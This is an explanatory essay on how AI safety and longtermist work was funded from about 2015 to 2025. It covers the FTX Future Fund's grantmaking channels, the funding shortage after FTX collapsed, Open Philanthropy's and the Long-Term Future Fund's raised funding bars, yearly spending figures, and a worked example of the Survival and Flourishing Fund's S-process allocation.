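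He then guessed that the real bar for longtermist grants had stood at 10 units in 2015, dropped to 2, and recovered to 3 by mid-2022 after markets fell. The bar for global health changed less. GiveWell's marginal charity went from about ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people in 2015 to seven times, then eight. Todd thought a twofold change in the bar would alter few decisions but a fivefold one could alter many. By that standard, the fall since 2015 was important but the recent recovery was not.

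The longtermist numbers were impressions, but a simple model gives similar ones. If the benefits of spending grow logarithmically, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. Wealth rising from $10 billion to $50 billion would then lower the bar from 10 to 2, as Todd guessed. Wealth would have to fall to about $33 billion for the bar to return to 3. In July 2022, Roman Ugarte repeated Todd's estimate with newer values in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* and still got $43 billion, which implies a bar of 2.3. Market losses alone therefore don't explain Todd's 3, though expectations of further losses might.

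### Owen Cotton-Barratt defends it

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had done research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was surprised by Todd's proposal. His reply, *What I mean by “funding overhang”* (2022), describes one flow of people who want to carry out projects and another of money that could pay for them. The two must be matched before any work happens.

When the flows of qualified people and money are about equal, adding to either produces more work. When there are far more qualified people than there is money to employ, most of them do something else. Extra money then allows more people to be employed, while extra people mainly improve the quality of those chosen. Cotton-Barratt thought many academic fields were like this, with too many candidates for each doctoral place or professorship.

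In a funding overhang, most of the money goes to other causes or into savings. Extra money raises salaries a little but barely changes how many people have jobs. Another good person with a good project can usually get funding without taking it from anyone else. Cotton-Barratt believed that longtermist work had been in this state for some time and would probably stay in it for a while, though not indefinitely.

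A commenter pointed out that this holds only for people who meet funders' standard. If 500 more people apply and none meets it, the surplus stays the same. Cotton-Barratt agreed, adding that the standard depended partly on how well people understood the field and on whether somebody could match them to the right role.

The two men disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggested. Both thought extra money was useful and that its value changed over time, but their terms describe different things. Donors can use Todd's bar to estimate roughly what another dollar will achieve, but a falling bar could mean either that donors have become richer or that good projects have become rarer. Cotton-Barratt's flows show whether people or money are scarce, which somebody choosing between a donation and a career needs to know. They don't show how good a project has to be to get funded, so an applicant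 who hears of an overhang may overestimate their chance of a grant.

### Money spent now and money saved

In the exchange that followed, Cotton-Barratt separated two questions that the argument had conflated. The first was how much more work an extra dollar would produce if spent now, which he was comfortable treating as roughly zero for some important work. The second was how much good an extra dollar would do overall, including later, which he did not want anyone to treat as zero. He estimated very roughly that $1 million would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million.

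Extra money can be valuable even when donors have more than they can spend well, because they can save it. Suppose donors have $300 million this year, but only $100 million worth of proposed projects meet their bar for funding. An extra $1 million spent now would go to higher salaries or weaker work, and might do a fifth as much good as $1 million spent on a strong project. If a donor instead invests it at 5% a year, it grows to about $1.48 million in eight years. Suppose there is a one-half chance that strong projects will need more money than donors have by then, and that the saved money does no good otherwise. Saving the $1 million is then worth about $740,000 of strong work on average, compared with $200,000 for spending it now.

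How fast donors should spend depends partly on whether their money might come too late. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median respondent thought donors should spend 3% of their capital each year. In a comment on his July 2021 post, Todd recalled that the upper quartile was closer to 7% and that some respondents chose 10%. One commenter who expected transformative AI around 2030 favoured 10% or more, because donors who spent slowly could reach that date with an "embarrassingly large amount of money" left. Another suggested that the best rate might be zero, since better opportunities could appear later. Cotton-Barratt found zero implausible. He argued that some grants are a form of investment, and that the best of them attract more money from careful donors than the stock market would return.

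Savings can also be lost. Sempere (2022), in *Measure is unceasing*, noted that Forbes put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022. By November it was almost entirely gone, according to Beaty and Gamboa (2022) in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*.

Cotton-Barratt thought small donors could still help during a funding overhang if they happened to know of a good project. They would save another funder the work of investigating it if that funder would eventually have paid for it, or else support a project that much larger funds had missed. Meanwhile, the largest donors, including the new FTX Future Fund, were looking for ways to spend faster. In May 2022, MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement to respond to its new wealth with "judicious ambition" (*Effective altruism and the current funding situation*).

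## 2022: how the FTX Future Fund tried to give money away quickly

MacAskill was one of four people who ran the Future Fund. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, and the other two were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. When they launched the fund on 28 February 2022, they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle give away as much as $1 billion. They had no specialist staff for AI or any other field. Their main aim for the first year was to learn which ways of giving would still work with very large sums.

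The Future Fund tried three ways of giving money away quickly. It held a three-week open call for applications and published a long list of projects it wanted to see. Through regranting, it gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. Its staff also made grants to projects they found themselves.

### Grants and dollars by channel

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by about mid-June. The dollar totals below don't quite add up because the fund rounded them.

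| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 15 | $5 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $500,000 | 76 | $20 million |

That is about 65 grants and $33 million per person for the four founding staff in less than four months, or 52 grants and $26 million per person counting a fifth who had just joined. Open Philanthropy made fewer than eight grants per employee in all of 2019, though some of its employees did other work.

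The comparison makes the Future Fund look better than it should. More than 100 regrantors and over a dozen outside advisers helped to choose its grants, and over half the money went through the staff-led channel, the least novel of the three. About $39 million of that went to just three recipients: Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the vaccine company HelixNano. The staff also thought that other funders would have paid for most of their best staff-led grants anyway, so dollars per staff member is a poor measure of how much new work the fund made possible.

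AI received 15% of the money but 29% of the grants, and regrantors made nearly four-fifths of those AI grants. The AI grants ranged from small stipends for students to $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. A $490,000 grant funded a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 people.

### The open call

The open call brought in more than 1,700 applications. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) reports that two people reviewed each one and that the fund decided on a large majority within roughly two weeks. If the four staff and 12 advisers had shared those 3,400 reviews equally and done nothing else for ten eight-hour days, they would have had about 23 minutes for each review. In practice, they rejected most applications quickly because the proposals had little to do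 with the fund's aims, and they took longer than two weeks to decide on about 12% of all applications.

First reviewers scored the applications out of 10. About 340 scored 6 or more, and the fund accepted 18% of these, or roughly 61. Another 390 or so scored at least 4 but less than 6, and judging by the fund's percentages, it accepted only about five of them. The staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases. If many of those were in the middle group, the fund could have saved a lot of work by rejecting everything below 6, though it would have missed perhaps eight grants, and nobody knows whether any of those was outstanding.

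The fund had hoped to attract technology founders who were sympathetic to its aims but unknown to it. Few applied, and most of the promising applicants already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism movement. One reader of the fund's update objected that three weeks gave somebody outside the movement with a full-time job very little time to apply. That seems right, so the low turnout is only weak evidence that such founders didn't exist.

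The fund had also asked for projects that could eventually grow very large. Some applicants responded by requesting tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the staff had wanted projects that started small and grew once they showed results. Successes included $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. But the open call took about twice as long as the staff had hoped, and they estimated that an hour spent on their other activities produced more than twice as much value as an hour spent on the call. They still thought the return was reasonable, but had no plans for another call in the next few months.

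### How regranting worked

The fund started with about 20 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in April. It wanted people with relevant expertise, good judgement and wide contacts, and leaned towards those without easy access to money. People could also apply or nominate others, and the fund made part of the selection at random, partly for fairness. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to use over about six months.

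A regrantor found a project, dealt with the people running it and sent a recommendation to the fund. According to the Future Fund's announcement of the programme, staff then screened the recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable purpose. They were less likely to approve money for organisations the movement's funders already supported. Otherwise they presumed the regrantor was right about the project's merits. They usually decided within 72 hours, and the fund then arranged payment.

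Regrantors were responsible for the quality of their own work, but they weren't employees and couldn't speak for the fund, which kept the list of regrantors private. If a grant went badly, the fund lost the money and would presumably take the public blame, while the regrantor risked lower pay and a smaller chance of another budget. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, including a bonus that depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had seeded. This rewarded finding good projects early, but paying for volume also gave regrantors a reason to make doubtful grants.

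### Local knowledge and favours

The staff liked regranting best. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before an offer from a law firm expired. Coefficient Giving's investigations usually take one to three months, which would have been too late.

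The time saving doesn't include the hours that regrantors worked. The fund moved work to them partly to gain evaluators without having to hire and train them. But by mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money.

The staff said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, even without deferring much to the regrantors. However, 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, so the staff could have agreed with all 11, disagreed with about three-quarters of the remaining money, and still reached 80%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the many small grants to individuals, where the fund depended most on the regrantors' judgement.

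The fund encouraged regrantors to look for opportunities in their own networks. People know most about their friends and colleagues but also have the most reason to favour them. A conflict-of-interest check can detect a shared employer more easily than a wish to help a friend.

Readers disagreed about whether secrecy made this worse. Some wanted a public list of regrantors so that applicants could find the right one. Others replied that applicants would flood the regrantors with requests and tailor proposals to what each had written online. One reader had heard from a former grantmaker who left the work partly because of the flattery. The same reader found private regrantors acceptable as long as outsiders could also use the open call. Once the fund suspended that call, people without contacts had no obvious way to apply.

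### Projects that others had refused

With more independent evaluators, a good project that one funder overlooked is more likely to get funded, but so is a harmful one. If 20 regrantors each independently have a 5% chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 64%. The fund relied on its central screen to catch harmful projects.

Grantmakers also face adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money are disproportionately those that other funders have examined and refused, sometimes for reasons they kept private. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes disguised cases from the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of safety research that a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised as common. Other applicants had already received a grant and produced nothing.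 Some refusals followed concerns about integrity, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Several donors had funded projects because they were confident that the fund would do so, although it had already turned some of those projects down.

Suppose that half of 100 projects are good, and that every funder independently accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The first funder accepts 40 good projects and 15 bad ones. After the second funder chooses from the rest, two good projects and about 25 bad ones remain. A third funder with the same acceptance rates will then accept about two good projects and seven bad ones. But if the first two funders refused projects because they had no time to read the applications, as Alfrink had alleged in 2019, their refusals are not evidence of the projects' quality.

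The obvious remedy is to ask other funders and experts who might know more. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) advises new grantmakers to do this, but warns that parts of those people's reasoning may be secret. The Future Fund often consulted people at Open Philanthropy, and its screening considered whether a grant might interfere with other grantmakers' work. After the open call, though, the staff wanted to change the form to collect more about applicants' existing funding and their applications elsewhere, which suggests that they had asked too little the first time.

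Careful vetting also has drawbacks. Linch described investigating minor concerns about one applicant, which turned out to be unfounded, then learning that another funder had already paid, apparently without the same checks. In reply to the post, a grantmaker from another programme imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good, so it might be a mistake to screen strictly and risk rejecting the best one. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm. How careful regrantors need to be depends largely on which example is more realistic. The grantmaker thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, but this was an intuition.

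### Complaints about easy money

By the spring of 2022, many people in the movement were uneasy about how freely its donors were spending. Critics said that free flights, retreats and dinners looked wasteful to outsiders and gave students a reason to adopt beliefs they hadn't examined. Some also feared that the money would attract people who wanted nothing else. One post quoted on the Longterm Wiki mentioned rumours of online groups devoted to gaming grant applications. It attributed this to incentives such as the $50,000 scholarships from the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students to which the Future Fund had given $5 million.

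Beckstead responded to some of these concerns in May, saying that the fund had spent little on community building so far and was not the main source of the spending people were complaining about. By mid-June, however, "Effective Altruism" was the fund's largest category, with 61 grants worth $34 million, including about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The category may have included more than community building, but the fund had become a large part of what worried the critics.

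Beckstead also denied that the fund approved grants carelessly. A typical grant needed a recommendation, a check for warning signs, the support of another staff member and a separate final review. Staff roughly estimated cost-effectiveness for only a minority of decisions, usually when they disagreed. They paid more attention to how important the problem was, how concrete the plans were and how fast the grantee's budget could sensibly grow.

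Most of the roughly 1,600 rejected applicants received no explanation. Beckstead said that good feedback would take too much time, and that badly worded feedback could lead to public arguments or threats of legal action. A reader who had sent feedback to candidates at Triplebyte, a recruitment company, suggested ticking boxes to insert prewritten advice, which took about 30 seconds per person. At that rate, 1,600 replies would take a little over 13 hours, plus the time to write the advice, so time alone seems a weak reason not to try it.

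Another reader compared the fund with Fast Grants, a rapid science-funding programme that had helped inspire it. Fast Grants could get by with a loose process because it was tiny compared with the National Institutes of Health, which provided over $40 billion a year. The Future Fund was on its way to becoming the movement's largest funder, and no comparable system existed to correct its mistakes. The reader wanted it to keep its speed but put much more work into its process and communication.

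### What eight months could test

The fund planned to review regranting systematically in October 2022, and FTX collapsed the following month. By then the fund had shown that a very small staff could commit more than $100 million within a few months if it relied on other people's judgement and made some large grants to organisations it already knew. The fund had also learned roughly how much staff time each channel took.

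The quality of the grants was harder to judge. In June the staff thought it was "too early to tell" how the new regranted projects would turn out, and they were assessing a programme they had designed. One reader suggested comparing projects just above and just below the fund's threshold a few years later, or using the partly random selection of regrantors to learn what made a good one. Either study would have needed several years of results from grantees with stable funding. FTX's collapse disrupted that funding, so a project's later failure might have nothing to do with how quickly the fund had approved it.

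The fund also closed before it faced much of the renewal work that builds up at older funders. Its staff had seen few recommendations that looked harmful, but serious damage may be rare and slow to appear. If one grant in 200 caused such damage, there would still be about a 27% chance that none of the 262 grants did.

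## Late 2022 to 2024: the shortage of money after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023). Grantees had to return many of the payments they received after 11 August.

The field also lost money it had expected but not yet received. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly those from AI and pandemics. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic funding for those risks by more than half. Under the logarithmic model, halving a field's money doubles the value of an extra dollar, so a cut of this size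 more than doubled it. Part of that increase depended on the earlier forecast, and a donor who had never believed the forecast would have seen a smaller change.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had regained about half of the loss.

### The pause and the ranking

Within days of the collapse, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments. It still made some urgent grants, usually small ones, that seemed very likely to pass any new funding bar. The pause lasted until about the end of December. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy reset its bar.

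The staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. Of any two grants, they ranked higher the one they would make if they could make only one. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, so the first $1 million might rank far above the second. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

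They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist grantmaking by dollar value clearly passed the new bar, or about 70% if tier 5 counted. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate.

Haydn Belfield, commenting on the announcement, counted 142 grants worth about $235 million in that period. Of that total, 55% would be $129 million. If total spending stayed the same, the other $106 million, or about $70 million a year, would become available for newcomers and projects that FTX had supported. Karnofsky expected spending to stay flat or rise, so the higher bar reflected stronger competition for the money more than a smaller budget.

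The percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's chances. The ten largest grants made up more than half of the $235 million. A $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, made up about 17% on its own, so moving it across the line would have changed the result by more than half the gap between 40% and 70%.

Benjamin Todd asked how much better a marginal grant now had to be, perhaps two or three times as good. Karnofsky could not say, because his staff had found the grants' value so hard to quantify that they had ranked them instead. In global health, where such estimates are easier, Open Philanthropy had roughly doubled its bar. Berger expected a rising bar to exclude a larger share of global health grants than of catastrophic risk grants, because the cost-effectiveness of global health grants clusters near the bar, while that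 of catastrophic risk grants varies widely. Even so, Karnofsky estimated that 45% of past longtermist spending would have fallen below the new longtermist bar.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. A reader from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, argued that a public list would show founders what to aim for and help other funders find gaps. Because the Long-Term Future Fund published its grants, the reader had been able to criticise it for neglecting policy, and other funders had then looked into the area. Others replied that people would treat a judgement of one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation. The leaders of two grantees, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers. Several readers also asked it to tell grantees their tiers privately, which would have avoided most of the objections.

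### How much to spend each year

To set a budget, Karnofsky's team asked what yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. Suppose a donor spends the same amount at the end of every year, the remaining money earns a return *r* after inflation, and it must run out after *n* years. The share of the original capital that the donor can spend each year is:

yearly share = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

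The formula works because money earns a return until the donor spends it. At a 5% return, the donor needs to set aside about 95 cents today to spend a dollar next year, and about 38 cents to spend a dollar in 20 years. The right yearly share is the one for which the amounts set aside for each year add up to the starting capital.

For 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so the share is 0.05 / 0.623, or 8.0%. For 50 years, it is 0.05 / 0.913, or 5.5%. Both match Karnofsky's figures. The table adds shorter periods.

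| Years until the money runs out | Share spent each year | Yearly spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231 million |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130 million |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |
| Never | 5.0% | $50 million |

Karnofsky chose a bar that would let spending roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. Spending would therefore start at about 4% of capital, less than the money would earn at a 5% return. He wanted room to grow because he expected good opportunities to increase faster than capital for a few years. He had also cautiously assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money.

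The shortage was therefore partly a choice about timing. Some readers thought it was a mistake to plan to have money left in 2073 when transformative AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. One suggested spending the AI share in 5 to 10 years, which would have meant three to six times the starting rate.

Karnofsky replied that donors might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when they would understand the situation better. He thought even a 10–25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason to keep money back. He would have spent faster if the grants just below the bar had looked good enough, but after looking through the ranking, he didn't think they did. His case therefore depended on the same rough judgements of quality as the ranking. With hindsight, the readers who worried about short timelines look closer to right, but that doesn't show that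 the grants rejected in 2023 would have been good.

### The Long-Term Future Fund raises its threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund had much less money to save. According to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and made 263 grants (30% of applications), worth about $9.1 million in total and $34,600 on average. In November 2022, after its chair, Asya Bergal, had looked at funding gaps across the field, the fund raised the average score an application needed from 2.0 to 2.5 out of a possible 5. It raised the threshold again to 2.9 in July 2023 because the fund itself was running short of money.

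The fund's staff invented hypothetical grants for different six-month budgets, which show what these decimals meant. Each row below lists some of the grants that the fund would probably add at that budget.

| Six-month budget | Score needed | Examples of grants added |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways advanced models fail; $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity team |
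| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $50,000 for a consultant to advise a think tank's new division on existential risk; $32,000 for a former research manager to treat a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a machine learning graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a series of essays about AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little to change research area; $58,000 for communications training |
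| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research; $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security |

Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a typical applicant excluded by the change from 2.0 to 2.5 as a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to pursue a mentor's research idea. The applicant was clearly able and interested but had no exceptional record, and the fund's managers didn't find the idea compelling. Before November 2022, that application would have narrowly passed. The first people to lose funding were thus often at the start of their careers, when a grant is the cheapest way to find out whether someone is good at research.

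The fund raised its threshold partly because donations fell and partly because it was receiving more and better applications. Keeping the old threshold of 2.0 would have required $7.5 million for six months, more than the fund had ever spent in such a period, so it would have had to become stricter even if donations had stayed the same.

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, including $200,000 for its running costs. It expected only $2.1 million, even with Open Philanthropy adding two dollars for every dollar from other donors. That would have paid for less than half of its recent grantmaking. Part of the gap came from the fund wanting to spend more, since the $6.2 million target was about a third higher than its recent spending.

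Fund managers had read the applications, so their accounts are better evidence than a general impression that money was tight, although they were asking for donations and had a reason to describe their unfunded projects generously. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, but the fund was on course to pay for far fewer. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, many of them for people who had just finished the alignment training programme SERI MATS and needed money to continue. He said he had reservations about the fund and was unsure how useful more than about $2 million would be.

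The fund quickly closed the worst of the gap. By 13 September it had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for that period. It still turned away projects it liked. In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund gave examples of grants at or just below its funding bar, including $25,000 for an international lawyer to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks and $6,000 for an engineer to do interpretability research at weekends.

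### Reports from other small funds

In July 2023 John Wentworth reported that alignment grantmaking as a whole had become short of money within the previous month or two. He wrote that donors who had held back because the field seemed well funded should give now, and that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less. He also thought grants for recruiting and training newcomers now made less sense, since the field could not pay all the researchers it already had.

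Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on conversations. One of his examples was Lightspeed Grants, a new programme largely funded by Jaan Tallinn. It had planned to give away $5 million, but about 600 applicants requested a total of roughly $150 million.

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) pointed out that such numbers don't establish a shortage, because outsiders didn't know how many applications were good enough. That seems right in principle, but good applications would have had to be very rare for there to be no shortage. Lightspeed could grant about 3% of the money requested. If even a tenth of the money requested was for worthwhile projects, the programme was short by $10 million.

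Skoglund and Jona suggested several reasons for the change besides FTX. By one rough count, the number of full-time technical researchers had grown from about 20 at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022. Funders had also become more confident about what to support, such as tests of dangerous abilities in AI models, and governments had begun to write rules and hold summits that policy groups hoped to influence. Five new grantmaking bodies had appeared in 2023, but the four with public budgets planned to give less than $10 million between them that year, not all of it for AI. Some of that money was not new, since Tallinn was already the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

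### Short of money and short of staff

Skoglund and Jona also found that the AI teams at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, lacked people to judge grants, while the small funds lacked money. They had gathered public statements and asked more than five knowledgeable people for comments. They called their conclusions "hot takes" and had not checked every source, but Open Philanthropy's own staff also said their teams had too few people to judge grants.

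Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised more than 20 jobs that autumn and said it had turned down potentially promising grants because nobody had time to investigate them. It also thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars, and that more staff time could correct this. Ajeya Cotra, who led its technical AI safety grantmaking, was the only person working mainly on that area until a colleague joined in October 2023. She started in November 2022 and spent her first few months assessing researchers who had lost FTX money. After that, renewals and referrals from existing advisers took up much of her time. As of September 2023, she was putting off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

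The five-person AI governance team was also short of staff. Its leader, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in *AMA* by Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023), a question-and-answer session for job applicants, that they were "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly". He had avoided hiring for several years because his strategy kept changing and he feared that new roles might soon disappear, but he now thought he should have started by 2021. On the technical side, two earlier grantmakers had left for other work, and few people with the right background wanted to replace them.

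Pay may have been part of the problem. Open Philanthropy aimed to pay at the 75th percentile of salaries at large foundations, but Zhang pointed out that technical researchers at safety nonprofits could earn up to about $400,000. A recruiter replied that Open Philanthropy had moderately raised the advertised pay for technical grantmakers and was planning a separate pay scale for them.

Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Both sides wanted more independence, so Open Philanthropy did not give more of its money to funds that had already read good applications. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to be able to disagree with its largest donor, and Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk to its reputation. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was stepping down as the fund's chair for the same reason. Independence has real benefits, but in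 2023 it kept some of the money from people who had time to spend it.

Even good applicants whom the Long-Term Future Fund rejected for lack of money could not easily go to Open Philanthropy instead. In a discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one participant expected that most of the fund's grantees would either wait many months for an answer or hear that Open Philanthropy had no time to assess them. Cotra was also especially cautious about new organisations with young founders, because they often brought complications that university research did not.

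A higher bar also makes careful vetting more valuable. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an investigator who discovers that a planned $200,000 grant would achieve almost nothing. Stopping the grant has the same effect as giving the funder another $200,000. When money is scarce, that sum can fund something better than it could have in 2021, so the investigator's work is worth more.

### What funders spent on AI safety

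McAleese added up grants for research on risks from advanced AI, leaving out work on problems such as bias and privacy. The table gives these estimates in millions of dollars. The 2022 figures come from an earlier version of the overview.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
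| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of these four | 117 | 80 | 81 |

Spending by these funders fell by about $37 million in 2023, and the loss of the Future Fund accounts for $32 million of that. Tallinn's increase that year nearly made up for Open Philanthropy's decrease, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy's increase nearly made up for Tallinn's decrease. Other sources, including the US National Science Foundation and a $9.9 million programme from OpenAI, brought McAleese's tally of 2024 spending to $111 million.

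The yearly changes are less reliable than the general level. McAleese counted each grant in the year the funder made it, so an $11 million commitment over five years appears entirely in one year. The Open Philanthropy figures also leave out at least some of its spending on training and community building. All of these sums are now out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* attributes about $400 million to Coefficient Giving for 2025 alone, though that figure may cover more kinds of work.

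The total amount granted is also a poor measure of the staff shortage. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023. Both figures were well above the annual totals of the previous several years, when more people had worked on the area. Still, she thought the amount could easily double with more staff. A small team could keep funding a few large grantees, but it could not get to know academics who might begin safety research or check what old grants had achieved.

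Berger wrote that the 2023 expansion of Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks had been "more about staffing than funding". Open Philanthropy's staff across all causes grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024 (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). By March 2024 it had issued a call for proposals on better tests of what AI agents can do, and its technical team spent about $25 million on such tests that year. The governance team opened its first request for proposals in 2024, and the $40 million call for technical research followed in 2025.

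## Methods for judging more grants with few grantmakers

Hiring and training grantmakers is slow, so funders have also tried to make more use of people who can already judge proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has such people evaluate grants for part of the year, using a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its funding grew from $2.01 million in a round at the end of 2019 to $34.92 million in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

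### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund first sends applications to a standing group of 30 to 40 evaluators called Speculators, who can approve a quick Speculation Grant. Only applicants who receive one are guaranteed a place in the main round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

The Recommenders, whom the fund invites for a single round, then declare conflicts of interest, mark the applications that interest them and investigate some of those. For each application they draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. A simple curve needs only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which extra money stops being useful, and how the value falls in between. The software does not allow the value of the next dollar to rise as funding increases.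 Recommenders read one another's notes, discuss their disagreements in meetings and revise their curves.

The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar. An algorithm then assigns the budget in small steps, traditionally $1,000 each. At each step, it picks the Recommender whom the funder currently values most and gives the money to the applicant whom that Recommender currently values most. It then moves along the curves and repeats until the money runs out.

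Suppose a funder has $600,000, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, and three applicants: a laboratory, a think tank and a training course. To keep the example short, grants increase in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good each Recommender expects from each successive step.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
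| Ana, think tank | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, think tank | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, course | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The funder values Ana's successive steps at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and Ben's at 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5. Taking the highest remaining value each time gives the first six steps in the order Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana.

| Step | Who chooses | Best options at that point | Who gets $100,000 |
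|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory 10, think tank 5 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ana | Laboratory 8, think tank 5 | Laboratory |
| 3 | Ben | Course 9, laboratory 4 | Course |
| 4 | Ana | Laboratory 6, think tank 5 | Laboratory |
| 5 | Ben | Course 6, laboratory 3 | Course |
| 6 | Ana | Think tank 5, laboratory 4 | Think tank |

The laboratory ends up with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the think tank with $100,000. Ana thinks the course is worthless but cannot stop Ben from funding it. Ben likes the laboratory but gives it nothing, because Ana has already funded the part he valued most.

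A committee that averaged the two sets of numbers would have given the laboratory $400,000 and the other two $100,000 each. The 2025 round included such an average as an extra, simulated Recommender, which directed $3.58 million. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a technical research group. By contrast, $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel focused on the risk that AI concentrates power. The other nine did not necessarily dislike the institute, since some of them may have been in Ben's position.

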